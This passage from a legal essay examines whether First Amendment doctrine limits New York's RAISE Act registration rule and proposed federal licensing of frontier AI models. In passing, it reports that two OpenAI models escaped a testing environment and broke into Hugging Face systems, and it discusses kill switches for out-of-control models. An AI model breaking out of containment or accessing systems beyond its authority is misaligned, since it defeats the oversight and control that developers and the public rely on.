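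Salib's argument is stronger for an individual answer that nobody at the company foresaw, and Barthold's is stronger for a policy the company adopted deliberately. A law that forbade Tamarack to train its model to be impartial, or required it to praise the governor, would override a decision that people at Tamarack had made. But firms try to stop their models from giving instructions for building illegal weapons, as Barthold notes. If Tamarack's model explains how to make a pathogen despite such efforts, Tamarack can hardly claim that the answer expresses its editorial judgment, though a user might still claim a right to read it.

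A Lawfare article whose authors include Salib and Doni Bloomfield applies the safety argument to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers to certify that a large model could not reasonably be expected to help cause mass casualties, or to take precautions against its misuse. The article describes general-purpose models as tools for expression and concludes that the bill would pass intermediate scrutiny. It also accepts that courts should strike down a law that forbids AI systems to criticize the government, and that California could not reject every safety certificate unread or set standards that no developer could meet.

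The rules on licensing still apply, however, even if a model is only a tool. Lakewood's newspaper racks were only tools for selling newspapers, and the mayor still could not license them at his discretion. Salib's theory would make it easier to justify what a license requires, but a legislature would be unwise to rely on it to leave out definite standards and deadlines.

### Algorithms and chatbots in court

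The Supreme Court came closest to these questions in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case that made facial challenges harder to win. Florida and Texas had limited the power of large social media platforms to remove or demote posts. The majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it chooses which of its users' posts to display and how to arrange them, even if algorithms carry out its rules. It offered this explanation as guidance for the lower courts, to which it returned the cases because they had not considered everything the laws covered.

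*Moody* supports Barthold where a developer writes a policy and a model applies it. But the majority said it was not addressing feeds that respond only to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a person with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. She did not answer the question, but judges have since taken it up. Barthold complains that a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision, also called *NetChoice v. Bonta*, relied on her opinion. That case concerned California's limits on personalized social media feeds for minors.

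A federal trial judge in Florida also relied on it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her teenage son died by suicide following conversations with a bot that imitated a television character. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case under the First Amendment. She declined, writing that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the output was speech, but she let the company raise its users' right to receive it.

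Barthold argues that Conway looked for human choice in the wrong place. He cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a Boston parade who let almost anyone march and did not edit each group's message. He adds that Jackson Pollock's paintings are protected even though he did not know where every drop of paint would land. These examples show that a speaker need not control every detail, but they don't establish that a developer speaks through each conversation its customers have, since Pollock looked at the canvas before he exhibited it and Tamarack never sees most of its model's answers.

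The parties in *Garcia* later settled, so Conway's ruling remains a preliminary decision by one trial judge. It also concerned compensation for a death, not official permission to release a model. A judge who let a family sue over a chatbot's conduct might still object if the state reviewed the chatbot's answers in advance. In both *Garcia* and *Defense Distributed*, the court expected the company to explain why its product was speech and was not satisfied with the explanation. *Defense Distributed* matters more for licensing because it is an appellate decision with a test that trial judges can apply to weights.

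### From the object to the instrument

Two of the six objects, including training, have received less attention in these cases. Training has no audience, so a developer cannot easily describe the computation as communication. The developer can still compare a rule on training to the tax on ink and paper, and Paradis would add that selecting the training data is expressive. Those arguments would be strong against a rule about which books or political views a developer may include, but weak against a requirement to report how much computing power it used.

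Hosted access has a better claim to protection than weights in one respect. If a state shut down Tamarack's service, millions of customers could no longer ask its model questions, but few of them would notice a limit on publishing its weights. A court could well treat the sale of access as commerce when reviewing a registration requirement and still take the users' rights seriously when the state refuses a license.

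The ratings in the table are estimates because courts have disagreed about code and have decided few cases on AI. The entries on registration assume a short form on which a large developer identifies itself.

| Object | Strength of the speech claim | Registration | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Very strong | Authors should not have to register before they publish | A prior restraint, which the government could justify only by an exceptional danger |
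| Source code | Strong if programmers read and discuss it; weaker if people only run it | Safer after publication than before it | A vague license would probably fail, as in *Bernstein*; a narrow rule about function could survive, as in *Corley* |
| Weights | Weak for most commercial releases; moderate for research or a model built to express a view | Low risk for a large company; higher for a pseudonymous individual | Probably intermediate scrutiny at most, but definite standards and deadlines would protect the law if a court found expression |
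| Training | Weak, unless the rule controls which ideas go into the data | Low risk | Resembles industrial licensing, though a rule limited to language models invites a challenge |
| Hosted access | Moderate, mainly because of users' right to receive information | Low risk for the developer; high if users must register too | Neutral security conditions are easier to defend than refusing the service altogether |
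| Outputs | Unsettled; strong if the rule targets opinions, weak if only a machine receives the output | Identifying the developer does not restrict any answer | A license that depends on the model's views would almost certainly fail; one that depends on dangerous instructions is uncertain |

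## New York's registration requirement for large frontier developers

From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the state and paid a share of the state's costs. The requirement is in section 1428 of the General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The statement consists mostly of names and addresses, which governments routinely collect from businesses. But Texas required little more of union organizers, and it lost *Thomas v. Collins* because an organizer could not lawfully speak until he had an organizer's card. New York's law similarly bars a developer from operating until it has filed.

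The legislature passed the Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq. The original bill would have required developers to test each model before deployment for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm and barred them from deploying a model that posed one, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It would also have required an annual independent audit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final version omits the deployment ban and the audit requirement.

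### What a developer must file and pay

Developers file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The statutory text, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires the statement to identify:

1. the developer and every name under which it does business
2. its principal place of business and each of its offices in New York
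3. its owners (a private company lists everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of at least 50%)
4. three people to contact, the first of whom must handle questions from DIGIT and other agencies

None of this concerns a particular model, so a developer with a current statement can release any number of models without filing again. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model changes or the reported information changes materially.

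The law gives no grace period for these updates. Suppose an investor buys 6% of Tamarack, a private company. Read literally, the law makes Tamarack's statement out of date the same day, so its chatbot is operating unlawfully until somebody updates the form. DIGIT could fix this with a rule allowing 30 days to report changes.

A developer's share of the costs is harder to predict than the paperwork. The law calls the shares "pro rata" but does not specify whether the state should divide the costs by company, revenue or number of models. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the Act. If New York recovered that full amount in equal shares from eight developers, each would owe $1.3 million.

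The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has narrow exceptions. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI, and Empire AI, the state's public-private computing consortium. Frontier developers with $500 million or less in revenue do not have to register, but they must publish a short report on each new frontier model and tell DIGIT about critical safety incidents.

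The Act counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as part of a model's training. This partly addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of thresholds that miss models like o1, but it still excludes the extra computation such models use when they answer.

A developer that doesn't file risks two kinds of penalty. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge $1,000 for each day the developer fails to file or to correct false information, plus any share it owes. A full year of these penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company covered. The attorney general can also sue a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a document the Act requires, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A disclosure statement could well be such a document, because the developer has to send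 it to DIGIT, but the Act does not settle this.

### The portal and the enforcers

Hochul announced on September 21, 2026, that registration would begin in November, and the online portal opened on November 10, about seven weeks before the deadline. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DIGIT's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, its deputy director for the RAISE Act.

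According to the National Law Review, a company registers by getting access to the portal, confirming that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submitting the statement. The Review also reports that the department wants covered developers to register by January 1. The Act separately requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Under the department's guidance, these summaries are due within 30 days after each calendar quarter, so Tamarack's summary for the first three months of 2027 would be due by April 30. A developer and DIGIT can agree in writing on a different schedule.

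A state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against a company that failed to register by the deadline, according to The Paypers, a news site covering the payments industry. Developers know the maximum penalties but not whether the state would warn them before imposing a penalty.

On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET), which will lead her office's enforcement of the Act. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) notes that she was still hiring its lawyers. James had already invited workers at AI companies to report dangerous or illegal conduct confidentially. Guha and colleagues found that disclosure duties fail when officials do not enforce them, as happened with clinical trials, but New York has at least assigned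 people and money to enforcement.

Also on November 10, Hochul launched a research center at Binghamton University to test AI systems independently. The center will work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks, the published documents that explain how each developer manages catastrophic risks. It has no power to delay a release. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models.

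### Registration as a precondition

Section 1428 makes registration a precondition for operating in New York. Tamarack does not have to wait for an official to judge its model, but it breaks the law if it operates there before filing and paying. The table lists the powers that usually distinguish a license from registration and shows how far the RAISE Act provides them.

| Power | In the RAISE Act? | Effect |
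|---|---|---|
| Reject a complete filing | No | With this power, DIGIT would be licensing developers |
| Demand more information | Yes, in broad terms | Harmless for plain facts; close to a power of refusal if officials judge the answers |
| Suspend or cancel a filing | No | With this power, DIGIT could license developers after they had started |
| Order a model offline | No, though a court might do so under another law | Depends on whether filing the form would end the order |
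| Approve a safety framework before release | No | With this power, DIGIT would be licensing each release |
| Fine a developer that has not filed | Yes, after notice and a hearing | Ordinary enforcement of a registration law |

The power to demand information is the most worrying of these. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and then lists the four kinds of information above. The state could argue that the list is only a minimum. A developer could reply that the list is exhaustive, because the legislature would have had no reason to specify percentages of ownership if DIGIT could ask for anything. Another section supports the state's reading by letting DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency.

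An added question is harmless if a clerk can tell whether the developer has answered it. DIGIT could ask Tamarack how many data centers it uses, and a clerk could check that the answer was a number. But suppose DIGIT asked Tamarack to explain why its model is safe, and treated an unconvincing explanation as an incomplete form. Tamarack would then have no current statement and could not operate, even though DIGIT had never formally refused anything. A developer could challenge this under Article 78, the New York procedure for asking a court to overturn an agency's action, but it could not lawfully operate its model in the meantime.

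The Act does not let DIGIT shut a model down, but it preserves remedies under existing law. One is section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business that engages in repeated or persistent illegality. James could argue that operating for months without a filing qualifies. An order against Tamarack would closely resemble the one Texas obtained against R. J. Thomas. Tamarack could end the case by filing the form, whereas a company that had lost a license would have to satisfy an official.

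Hochul has also suggested requiring "kill switches", which Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes as emergency mechanisms for isolating or turning off an advanced model that is out of control. A law that only required developers to build and test them would set a safety standard, like a requirement to install fire doors. But if officials could operate the switches, or order a developer to, they would have the power to revoke permission. The concern about Hadfield's "off-switch" would then apply to New York too, and the law would need the same limits.

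### The case for and against the requirement

Tamarack's strongest argument would concern published weights rather than its chatbot. Suppose it wants to post a model's weights for free with a paper explaining how the model works, and a court accepts that the release is expression. Section 1428 would make the release unlawful until Tamarack had filed and paid. Texas lost even though its card was free and easy to get. Tamarack could also argue that New York would learn the same names and addresses if it let developers file within a month after release and fined late filers.

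The payment requirement gives Tamarack another argument. In *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), the Supreme Court let a town charge parade organizers a fee to cover its administrative costs. Two years later, in *Murdock v. Pennsylvania*, it struck down a flat license tax on Jehovah's Witnesses who distributed religious literature, because a state may not charge people for exercising a constitutional right. New York's fee looks more like the one in *Cox*, since it is supposed to cover only the cost of administering the Act. But in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Court rejected a parade fee partly because the county administrator had no standards for setting it. New York should therefore publish a formula for its fee before it bills developers.

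Tamarack could also attack subdivision 2 of section 1428, which refers to all the information DIGIT requires. If a court read that phrase as letting DIGIT decide case by case what counts as complete, it could find the unbridled discretion that *Lakewood* forbids. Tamarack might then be able to challenge the requirement on its face without showing, under *Moody*, that most of its applications are unconstitutional. New York could not defeat that challenge with a promise to be reasonable alone, and it could not point to an established practice because the portal opened only in November.

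New York would begin its defense by pointing out that section 1428 covers a handful of large companies, most of which sell access to their models. Justices Rutledge and Stevens both left open the possibility of regulating people who ask for money, and *Harriss* upheld a duty on paid lobbyists to register before they began work.

The state can also argue that section 1428 barely delays anyone. The permit requirement in *Watchtower* stopped a resident from crossing the street on a Sunday to discuss the mayor. Tamarack can file in January and publish whenever it likes for the next two years, provided the details it filed stay the same. The form does not require a description of what Tamarack will publish, and it applies equally to a model that praises Hochul and one that mocks her. DIGIT's fines are small for a company of Tamarack's size, whereas R. J. Thomas faced jail.

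Federal trial courts in New York follow the Second Circuit, and some of its precedents help the state. In *Vartuli*, it let the government require a seller of automatic trading software to register, although that ruling depended on customers following the software mechanically. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to labels that Vermont required on products containing mercury, even though the labels were meant to reduce pollution, not to correct misleading advertising. California's training-data law might have been easier to defend in New York than it was before Judge Bernal.

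The list of owners is harder to defend than other parts of the form. Investors in a private company are not usually joining a cause, so *Bonta* gives them less protection than charity donors. But the Act requires DIGIT to publish a list of the developers that have filed, withholding only the contact details. It exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from public-records requests, but not disclosure statements. Unless some other law protects the names, the public may be able to see who owns 5% of Tamarack. New York can reasonably say that it needs to know who controls a company with dangerous technology, but it would have more trouble explaining why it needs the name of someone who sold her shares four years ago.

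Section 1428 should survive a challenge by a company that sells a hosted model. The outcome is much less certain for a company that publishes weights to communicate research, because the *Thomas v. Collins* argument does not depend on how burdensome the form is. DIGIT could strengthen its position considerably with a rule that limits the form to the four listed items and treats a statement as filed when the developer submits it. The legislature could remove most of the remaining risk by allowing developers to file after a release.

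Other parts of the Act are more open to constitutional challenge. Large developers must write and publish a safety framework on topics the state has chosen, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk with each new frontier model. These duties resemble the climate-risk reporting requirement that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *Sanchez*, although Ninth Circuit decisions don't bind courts in New York. The Act has a severability clause, so section 1428 could remain in force even if a court struck down the rest.

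As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over the RAISE Act. NetChoice sued New York on November 13 over a different law that requires social media platforms to display warnings about harm to young users. The Straits Times' *New York sued over law requiring social media ‘warning label’* reports that the group objects to repeating the state's "preferred message". Section 1428 does not require companies to repeat anything to their users. But NetChoice would be an obvious plaintiff in a challenge to the RAISE Act, because its members include Google and Meta, which both build large AI models.

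Elon Musk's xAI is another. It has challenged California's training-data law, and CBS News' *Elon Musk's xAI sues to stop Minnesota law banning nudification technology* reports that it also sued Minnesota over a ban on software that makes fake sexual images of people. A developer could also sue in a New York court under the state constitution, which protected the bookstore in *Arcara* after the First Amendment had not.

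### California and Illinois

New York copied much of the RAISE Act from California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The two laws have the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and much of the same language about safety frameworks and transparency reports. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. It has no equivalent to section 1428, so a large developer in California has to publish and report but does not have to register before operating. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York.

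Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, contains similar requirements and adds independent audits of a developer's compliance. Such an audit is a form of reporting if the developer may keep operating whatever the auditor finds, but it would be certification if the developer needed the auditor's approval before a release.

AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would require auditors to enroll with a state agency before performing certain audits of AI systems, and would let people report an auditor's misconduct. Registering auditors does not prevent anyone from releasing a model, so it raises fewer First Amendment problems than section 1428. The bill could still affect developers indirectly if another law required them to use an enrolled auditor and the agency could remove lenient auditors from the list.

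Legislators moved toward publication and reporting partly because of the controversy over California's SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). By 2026 they were following a common pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks across the three enacted laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

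That argument supports publishing safety frameworks more than it supports a ban on unregistered operation. With a published framework, the public can see what a company has promised and check whether it kept the promise, which a list of offices and owners doesn't allow. New York can defend its registry as a way of knowing whom to contact and bill, but DIGIT could get that information without making late filers' models unlawful.

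### One state's rules for a national product

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has inferred from this power that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. A developer could use it to challenge section 1428 without showing that releasing a model is speech.

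In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures. California imports nearly all of its pork, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. They did not claim that the law treated them worse than Californian farmers. All nine justices rejected the producers' proposed rule, and Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that the Court's main concern had been discrimination against outsiders.

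The producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. They lost on this point too, five to four, but the justices gave different reasons. Gorsuch and two others doubted that judges could weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. The other six thought courts could apply *Pike* in such cases, so a developer can still use it.

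After *Ross*, Tamarack would gain little from showing that New York's law affects its business in Texas. Section 1428 covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it sets no rules for how to train a model. The burden is a short form and a fee, which a court is unlikely to consider clearly excessive. Developers can also meet both New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and California's reporting requirement by sending the two reports at the same time.

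Critics of state AI laws think *Ross* leaves stronger limits in place. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Frazier disputed that recent Commerce Clause decisions had relaxed the limits on states. The Civitas Institute, a research center in Texas, urges particular caution when states regulate how companies train and deploy models, because one state's mistake could deprive all Americans of useful innovations. This objection would be serious if a state prescribed training methods, but it has less force when a state requires a company to give its address.

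New York's ban covers developing a model "in part" in the state. If one of Tamarack's engineers moved to Brooklyn and worked from home, New York could claim that Tamarack was developing its model there, even if the company had no customers in the state. A court might find that connection too slight. Section 1428 would also in practice delay the publication of weights everywhere, because Tamarack can block New York users from its chatbot until it has filed, but it can't realistically stop New Yorkers from getting copies of published weights.

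The exemption for colleges and universities "in New York State" looks discriminatory, because a university in New Jersey doing the same research does not qualify. Courts judge open discrimination against out-of-state parties much more strictly than a law that burdens in-state and out-of-state parties alike. Tamarack probably could not raise this objection, since it does not compete directly with universities. Few if any universities have trained a model above the threshold, so the problem may never reach a court. The legislature could fix it by exempting accredited universities wherever they are.

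### Federal efforts to displace state laws

Congress can directly override, or preempt, state AI laws because valid federal statutes prevail over state law. A federal statute can do so expressly, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one or intrudes on a field that Congress meant to regulate alone. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. States continued to legislate, and New York later enacted the RAISE Act.

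President Donald Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the original Act. It called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI instead of 50 different state ones. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* explains that the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws under the First Amendment and the Commerce Clause, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. The order does not itself cancel a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a judge, using much the same arguments as a developer. Its First Amendment claim might be weaker than a developer's, because the speech rights at stake belong to the company and its users.

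The White House announced a national legislative framework in 2026, and the November elections have made federal legislation more likely. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that the new majorities in Congress have promised to act on AI. The law firm also thinks that the laws of New York, California and Illinois already amount to a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. This weakens the complaint that developers face conflicting state rules, though only New York has a provision like section 1428.

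Whether a federal statute such as the proposed FRONTIER Act displaced section 1428 would depend mainly on its provisions on state law. A federal duty to register would not automatically conflict with New York's, because Tamarack could file both forms. Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports if they send New York a copy. The Act has no such provision for registration, so unless Congress preempted section 1428 or New York amended it, a developer on a federal register would still have to file in New York and pay its share.

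## Proposed licenses for frontier models tested against the case law

New York makes a large developer file a form before it operates, but officials there cannot reject the form on the ground that a model looks dangerous. Several federal proposals would let officials stop a model on that ground, either before its release or in an emergency afterwards. Congress has not passed any of them, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

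### What each proposal would control

In 2023, OpenAI advocated licensing, according to CSIS, and Senators Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) published a framework that called for licenses for advanced models. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) describes how such a system could work. Microsoft might need a license for a data center, while OpenAI might need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Each license could carry conditions, such as protecting the model's weights from theft or testing the model at intervals during training.

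Smith warned that licensing only deployment would miss dangers that arise earlier, such as theft of the weights. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, according to a news report posted by Ted Lieu's office. The incident supports Smith's warning, because a deployment license would not have covered a test inside the company.

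Hawley and Blumenthal's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require less than a full license. Developers would submit product information to the Energy Department before deploying an advanced system, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Hawley's office. LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, says the department would have 90 days after enactment to set up a testing program, and noncompliant developers would owe at least $1 million a day. The opening section of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) calls for tests that generate "data-driven options for managing emerging risks", which suggests that the results are mainly for Congress. If developers have to submit their models but do not have to pass, the bill is closer to registration as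 a precondition, though its form would be far more intrusive than New York's. But if the department could hold up deployment until it finished testing, the delay would work like a refusal.

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a license. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it on September 18, 2026 and introduced it on November 10. Under the terms described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying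 the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled on July 23, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model the department considered too dangerous, and would require companies to build the technical means to obey, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill requires no approval before release, but it would give officials a power like that of revoking a license, as under Hadfield's "off-switch".

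The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies mainly on publication and audits. Frontier developers would publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organizations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The government would license the auditors. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which could end New York's separate registration duty, depending on the final wording.

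| Proposal | Before release | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | A license for advanced models | Refusing the license | An outline, not a bill |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Information for the Energy Department, and testing | Heavy daily fines for not taking part | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, with no later action listed by mid-2026 |
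| American AI Security Act (2026) | NSA review of up to 60 days | Deployment generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Referred to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | No approval, but a working means of shutdown | Emergency orders from Homeland Security | Under consideration in the House in mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Published plans and outside audits | Emergency suspension by the commerce secretary | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September, when Obernolte hoped for a November hearing |

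### Mark and Scher's four safeguards

Mark and Scher think a license to release a model can be constitutional even if the release is speech. Drawing on *Freedman* and later licensing cases, they say an administrative prior restraint needs clear standards for approval and refusal, a prompt decision and access to a court, and that the government must justify any refusal. They add that a content-neutral scheme regulating only the time, place and manner of speech would not need these safeguards. That is too broad, because even Chicago's content-neutral park permit scheme had to have adequate standards and effective court review.

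Much of their confidence comes from their view that safety tests check for dangerous conduct and do not censor opinions. They contrast such tests with the censorship in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when a user asks about the Tiananmen Square protests. But they admit that conduct and opinion are hard to separate, because language models act by producing text. Training a model to pass one test can also change its answers elsewhere. They cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code led them to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, and research suggesting that safety training can worsen political bias. Tamarack could argue that a license requiring it to retrain its model would alter the model's political answers, even if the test concerned only pathogens.

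If a court applied strict scrutiny for that reason, Mark and Scher would turn to *Holder*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the ban on advising terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. *Holder* helps show that the government can have a compelling interest in preventing an uncertain harm. But the statute in that case punished people after they acted and did not require them to get permission first, so *Holder* does not show that a licensing requirement would survive strict scrutiny.

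Mark and Scher's fourth safeguard also conflicts with the regulation they have in mind. They describe approval as requiring companies to show that a product is safe, as drug makers do, but *Freedman* requires the government to go to court and prove its case. A license modeled on drug approval would therefore survive only if a court applied the more relaxed rules for officials who do not judge content. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supervised the project, describes the analysis as a starting point.

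Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections. This approach is attractive because courts would strike down a statute without those protections if they decided that weights are speech. If they decided otherwise, including the protections would only give developers more procedure than the Constitution requires.

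### A licensing statute in six clauses

To see what the insurance would cost, suppose Congress creates a licensing office in the Commerce Department with these rules:

1. **Trigger.** No one may publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without a license.
2. **Standard.** The office shall grant a license unless publication would pose an unreasonable risk to public safety.
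3. **Deadline.** The office shall decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application.
4. **Silence.** If the office does not decide in time, the application is denied.
5. **Secret evidence.** If the applicant sues, the office may show classified evidence to the judge alone.
6. **Revocation.** The office may revoke a license whenever it finds that the model is dangerous.

Tamarack applies to publish its weights along with a research paper.

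If weights are not speech, the trigger clause needs only a rational basis and passes easily. If they are speech, a computing threshold is still content-neutral, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *O'Brien* and *TikTok*. The government could point out that Tamarack can publish its paper and keep selling hosted access in the meantime, but the clause also delays harmless models. Congress could reduce that burden by giving a license within a few days to any model that scores below a fixed level on published tests.

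**Standard.** Congress has long told regulators to control "unreasonable" risks from toxic chemicals. If a court treats weights like chemicals, it would mainly ask whether the office had considered the evidence and explained its decision. If weights are speech, the clause fails under *Lakewood*, because a judge could not tell whether a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is unreasonable, or whether the office may weigh the model's benefits against it. The original version of New York's RAISE Act used much the same phrase.

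A definite standard would state the danger and how to measure it. For example, the office could refuse a license only if the model doubled the share of novices who completed a specified laboratory task, or broke into a test network without human help. Tamarack could still argue that the laboratory test is based on content, and if it won, the full *Freedman* procedure would apply. The office would also have to license a model that was dangerous only in ways Congress had not listed.

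**Deadline.** If a developer has no speech claim, the Constitution sets no fixed timetable, though federal law lets a court order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. If the developer does have a speech claim, the clause has two faults. The clock starts only when the application is "complete", so the office can delay the start by asking for one more document. Sixty days is also probably too long if the office judges content, since the Court in *Teitel* rejected a slightly shorter process. The 60-day limit is easier to defend if the criteria are neutral, since Littleton's officials had about 40 days.

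A shorter deadline might not leave enough time for the laboratory work in an uplift study, which may take weeks. Congress could have Tamarack give the office access as soon as training ends, while the company is doing its own testing. Most of the results would then be ready when Tamarack applied, and the formal decision could be quick.

**Silence.** If weights are speech, treating silence as a denial lets an official suppress a release by ignoring the application. Tamarack would have a denial to appeal, which an indefinite delay would not give it, but the judge would have no stated reasons to review. Even if weights are not speech, an unexplained denial could fail in court, because agencies generally have to explain their decisions.

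The American AI Security Act, by contrast, treats the office's failure to meet a deadline as permission. That is much safer constitutionally but riskier for the public, since an understaffed office could allow the release of model weights that nobody can take back. Congress could address this by letting the office ask a court for a brief extension before the deadline if a test result justifies one.

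**Secret evidence.** If the government has the burden of proof, it cannot easily meet it with evidence that Tamarack's lawyers have no chance to answer. In the TikTok case, the government filed classified material, but the Supreme Court relied only on the public record. Due process gives a company some protection even without a speech claim. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence.

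Congress could let a lawyer with a security clearance see the secret material, and require an unclassified summary for Tamarack. The summary would matter for safety as well as fairness, because if the office has found a way to get pathogen instructions out of the model, Tamarack's engineers need to know enough to fix the flaw.

**Revocation.** Once Tamarack has published its weights, revoking its license can stop it from distributing more copies but cannot recall the existing ones. If weights are speech, the revocation resembles the order in *Near*, and a judge would be reluctant to restrain something already public. If weights are not speech, Tamarack could still usually demand a hearing. The revocation clause would matter much more in a statute that also licensed hosted models.

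The table gives a revised version of each clause. The statute would also need to require the office to justify a refusal in court and the judge to decide by a set date.

| Clause | Revision | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Same threshold, with a license in five days for models that score below a published level | Close study of models that pass the quick tests |
| Standard | Refusal only if the model crosses a stated level on a named test | Power to stop dangers that Congress did not list |
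| Deadline | 30 days from application, with access from the end of training | Time to repeat a doubtful test |
| Silence | Approval, unless the office has asked a court for an extension | A margin for error when it is short of staff |
| Secret evidence | Access for a cleared lawyer and a summary for the developer | Some secrecy |
| Revocation | Suspension for seven days on specified new evidence, then a court order | Power to keep a model down on its own judgment |

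Vagle's revisions would protect the licensing law if courts hold that weights are speech, but they also limit Congress, and the new standard limits it most. If weights turn out not to be speech, Congress will have unnecessarily given up the power to refuse a license because of an unforeseen danger. It could limit that loss by writing a broader standard that takes effect only if the courts hold that weights are unprotected. The other revisions give up less and are mostly worth making anyway, because even a company with no speech claim is usually owed a fair procedure.

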